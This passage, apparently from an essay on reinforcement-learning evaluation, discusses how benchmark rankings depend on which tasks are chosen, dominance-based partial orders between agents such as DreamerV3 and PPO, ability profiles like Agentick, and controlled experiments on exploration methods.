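Most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 settings tried. But on the continuous-control datasets, the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle than their scores did. A team can therefore find good settings for every algorithm and still stop too early to know which algorithm is best. The dispute over SimPLe and Rainbow was an extreme case because the tuning was for the wrong frame budget.

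### Whether the tasks are a fair sample

Omi and colleagues also tested how much the winner depends on the choice of tasks. They drew random subsets of their 57 continuous-control datasets, 2,000 at each of several sizes, and ranked the algorithms on every subset. The table shows how often an algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both the interquartile mean and the optimality gap.

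| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

With 25 datasets, the figure fell to about 10%. These percentages leave out subsets on which the two measures gave different winners. All the subsets were also drawn from the same 57 datasets, so results on a new collection of tasks might disagree more often.

A researcher who wanted a particular result could get it more often by choosing the datasets than by drawing them at random. Among their random subsets, Omi and colleagues found a subset of 12 datasets that clearly favoured ACT, the overall winner, a subset of 10 that favoured Decision Transformer, and another subset of 12 that favoured BCQ. Subsets of this size don't look suspicious, because the original Decision Transformer paper used 12 combinations of environment and dataset for continuous control.

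The ranking also depended on the kind of task. CQL, which deliberately makes cautious estimates of return, came last of ten algorithms in continuous control but third of five on Atari, ahead of Decision Transformer and far ahead of BCQ. All four of the other algorithms tested on Atari had beaten it in continuous control. Omi and colleagues suspected a fault in their version of CQL, but the original code performed about as well on the same datasets.

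Even within continuous control, when datasets were grouped by source, such as human players, scripts and trained agents, rankings agreed only weakly between groups. Kendall's tau averaged about 0.17 between these groups, compared with about 0.26 between random groups of the same sizes.

Applying any of this to DreamerV3 or PPO is an inference, because those agents learn by interaction and JumpStart doesn't include them. Part of the instability came from who had recorded the data, which isn't a problem for an agent that collects its own experience. But the strengths of agents that learn by interaction also vary from task to task, as the two versions of Hopper showed. DeepMind Control and ProcGen usually have 16 to 20 tasks, within the range of sizes that Omi and colleagues tested. It seems reasonable to expect that other tasks would sometimes have produced other winners, but not to assume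 a rate of 15% to 25%.

A ranking across suites rests on an even smaller sample: six suites, two of which share their games. Three came from DeepMind, and nobody drew the six at random from a list of problems that matter. These limits matter only if the ranking is meant to cover problems in general rather than performance on these suites.

### Agents that lead everywhere

Some comparisons survive most of these difficulties. DreamerV3 scored higher than PPO in all eight domains that Hafner and colleagues tested. When one agent leads on every suite, it dominates the other, and no choice of suite weights can reverse the order. Write D₁, D₂ and so on for DreamerV3's scores, P₁, P₂ and so on for PPO's, and w₁, w₂ and so on for the weights. If every D is larger than the matching P, no weight is negative and at least one is positive, then:

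w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … > w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …

The units don't matter either, because rescaling a suite's scores doesn't change which agent leads on it. Every sensible voting rule also puts DreamerV3 ahead. This pair can therefore be ranked without settling the premises about scales and weights.

A ranking based on dominance also holds up when a single result is in doubt. PPO's settings were badly suited to the small budget of Atari 100k, but DreamerV3 still leads in the other seven domains if that comparison is discarded. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If two agents were equally good and the domains were independent, one or the other would lead in all eight less than 1% of the time.

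DreamerV3's lead over PPO is in suite averages, and weighting the tasks within a suite differently can reverse the order. PPO beat DreamerV3 on four ProcGen games and on DMLab's visual search task, where it scored 76.6 to DreamerV3's 40.1. The comparison also used only one configuration of PPO, at budgets that Hafner and colleagues chose. The lead may not hold on a problem unlike any of the eight domains, although DreamerV3 is the better first guess there because it led on such varied tasks.

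Dominance gives a partial order, ranking one agent above another only when the first does at least as well on every suite and better on at least one. In the results of Fujimoto and colleagues, the three continuous-control benchmarks produce a complete order, which from best to worst is MR.Q, TD-MPC2, DreamerV3 and PPO. The evidence for placing TD-MPC2 above DreamerV3 is weak, because TD-MPC2 leads by only 492 to 463 on Control from images and the confidence intervals overlap. A partial order that accounts for this uncertainty would leave the pair unranked.

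With Atari added, MR.Q and DreamerV3 can no longer be ranked against each other, because DreamerV3 leads on Atari. Both still rank above PPO. TD-MPC2 has no Atari scores, so its place is unknown. In general, adding a suite can remove the ranking between two agents, but it can't rank two agents that have each beaten the other on some suite. The more varied the suites, the fewer pairs of agents can be ranked, and the leading agents are usually the first to become unranked.

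### Profiles of abilities

A profile keeps the scores for different abilities separate, as BSuite does with its seven categories. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) is a newer example, with 37 small grid-world tasks in six categories. It can test both agents that learn from scratch and language models, and it rescales each score so that random play scores 0 and a strong hand-written program scores 1.

Three agents each lead at least one category. A small language model trained on 250,000 examples of expert play has the highest overall score, 0.447, and leads in navigation, planning, reasoning and memory. GPT-5 mini, a general language model from OpenAI with no training on the tasks, leads in generalisation with 0.437. PPO leads in tasks with several agents, with 0.432. Berseth writes that the experiments are not meant to identify a best agent.

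The overall score would hide PPO's lead, since PPO ranks fourth overall. But a profile still depends on the other premises. PPO trained separately for each task and difficulty level, 148 times in all, while GPT-5 mini had no training on Agentick, and Berseth notes that these conditions were unequal. The generalisation category also contains only three tasks, so its winner may depend heavily on which three they are. Each category score is itself an average with equal weights.

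Profiles help most when a user knows which abilities a problem requires, as with BSuite's exploration score when rewards are rare.

### Experiments that test explanations

Jordan and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from the amount of computation that reliable rankings require. They argue that a benchmark result should not be the only evidence for an algorithmic idea, because even a perfect ranking doesn't show why an algorithm did well. They want researchers to put more effort into controlled experiments that test how an algorithm works. Of the 144 non-theoretical reinforcement-learning papers they surveyed from NeurIPS 2022, 131 contained benchmark comparisons and only 51 contained such experiments.

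In one of their own experiments, Jordan and colleagues studied two ways for agents to explore. Some agents give themselves a bonus for rarely tried actions, and others start episodes in places they have rarely visited. Jordan and colleagues asked whether these methods improve an agent's policy everywhere or only in the places the agent usually visits, whereas a benchmark would compare the methods' final scores.

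The experiment used a small grid of four connected rooms with two goals. One goal was 10 steps from the start and gave a reward of 5, and the other was 17 steps away and gave 10. Because the grid was small, the researchers could calculate the best achievable return from every square and compare it with the return each agent's policy would get from there. They ran each method 100 times.

The methods that changed the starting place improved the policy over more of the grid, and did about as well as starting each episode on a random square. This suggests using them in problems where an agent has to act well from unusual situations and the designer can choose where episodes begin. No method came close to the best possible values. Jordan and colleagues suspect that the learning rate should have decreased over time, which another small experiment could check.

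Several of the most informative results on the six suites come from experiments like this. Two examples are van Hasselt and colleagues' test of learned models against replay and Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's test of MBPO with a perfect model, neither of which depends on a ranking of all agents.

An explanation from a controlled experiment on a small grid may fail for an agent with a large neural network, where the network's errors mix with the effects of the exploration method. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge this and still use benchmarks to check that an idea works outside a controlled experiment. This check can use fewer runs than a ranking because it supports a more modest claim than first place. They also ask researchers to report both where the algorithm fails and where it succeeds.
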